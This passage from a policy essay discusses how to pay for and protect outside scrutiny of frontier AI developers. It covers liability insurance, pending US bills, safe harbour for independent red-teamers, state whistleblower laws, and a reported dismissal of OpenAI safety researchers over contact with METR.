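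LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a stronger reason to investigate before it sets a price than a referee who can lose only a client. But the insurer doesn't pay for harm above the policy limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that does $10 billion of harm, and the policy pays up to $1 billion. A safety test that leads to repairs and halves the chance would save the insurer $5 million in expected payouts and prevent $50 million in expected harm. The insurer would pay for some tests that a developer would skip, but not for all the worthwhile ones.

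Congress is considering several proposals, none of which had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a lack of evidence would count against the developer, as it did under Anthropic's old policy. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the people searching would not depend on the developer for fees.

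### Risks to the people who search

Outside researchers who test AI models without an invitation can lose their accounts or face legal action, because companies' terms of use often forbid the techniques these tests need. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Casper and colleagues propose that governments require developers to document whether they offer such a safe harbour. The California, New York and Illinois laws let members of the public report incidents to the state, but don't protect people who report from the developer's response.

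Employees have more protection. In California, developers may not punish staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law if those staff assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The IRS must meet the same standard to impose a civil fraud penalty.

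Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's anonymous reporting channel as an improvement on California's rules, but California's law has almost the same requirement. The firm also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. When employees can safely report hidden incidents, those incidents are more likely to come out. This raises the expected penalty for hiding them, and costs far less than hiring more inspectors.

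In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

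The public accounts don't settle which side is right. A company needs rules about what its staff may share, and it may have enforced them fairly. But the researchers who remain can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so they may talk to evaluators less. Those conversations can be productive, as Anthropic's work with METR showed.

The state laws would do little for a researcher in this position. California protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, and managers or colleagues who can act on the problem. Illinois also protects reports to a state agency. Neither state protects reports to an outside evaluator, even one the developer has invited in, and both protect only reports of a serious danger or a violation. These laws would not protect ordinary discussion of a test result with METR, although other employment laws might. Legislators could extend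 protection to reports made to invited evaluators, but they would then have to decide which company secrets an employee may share with them.
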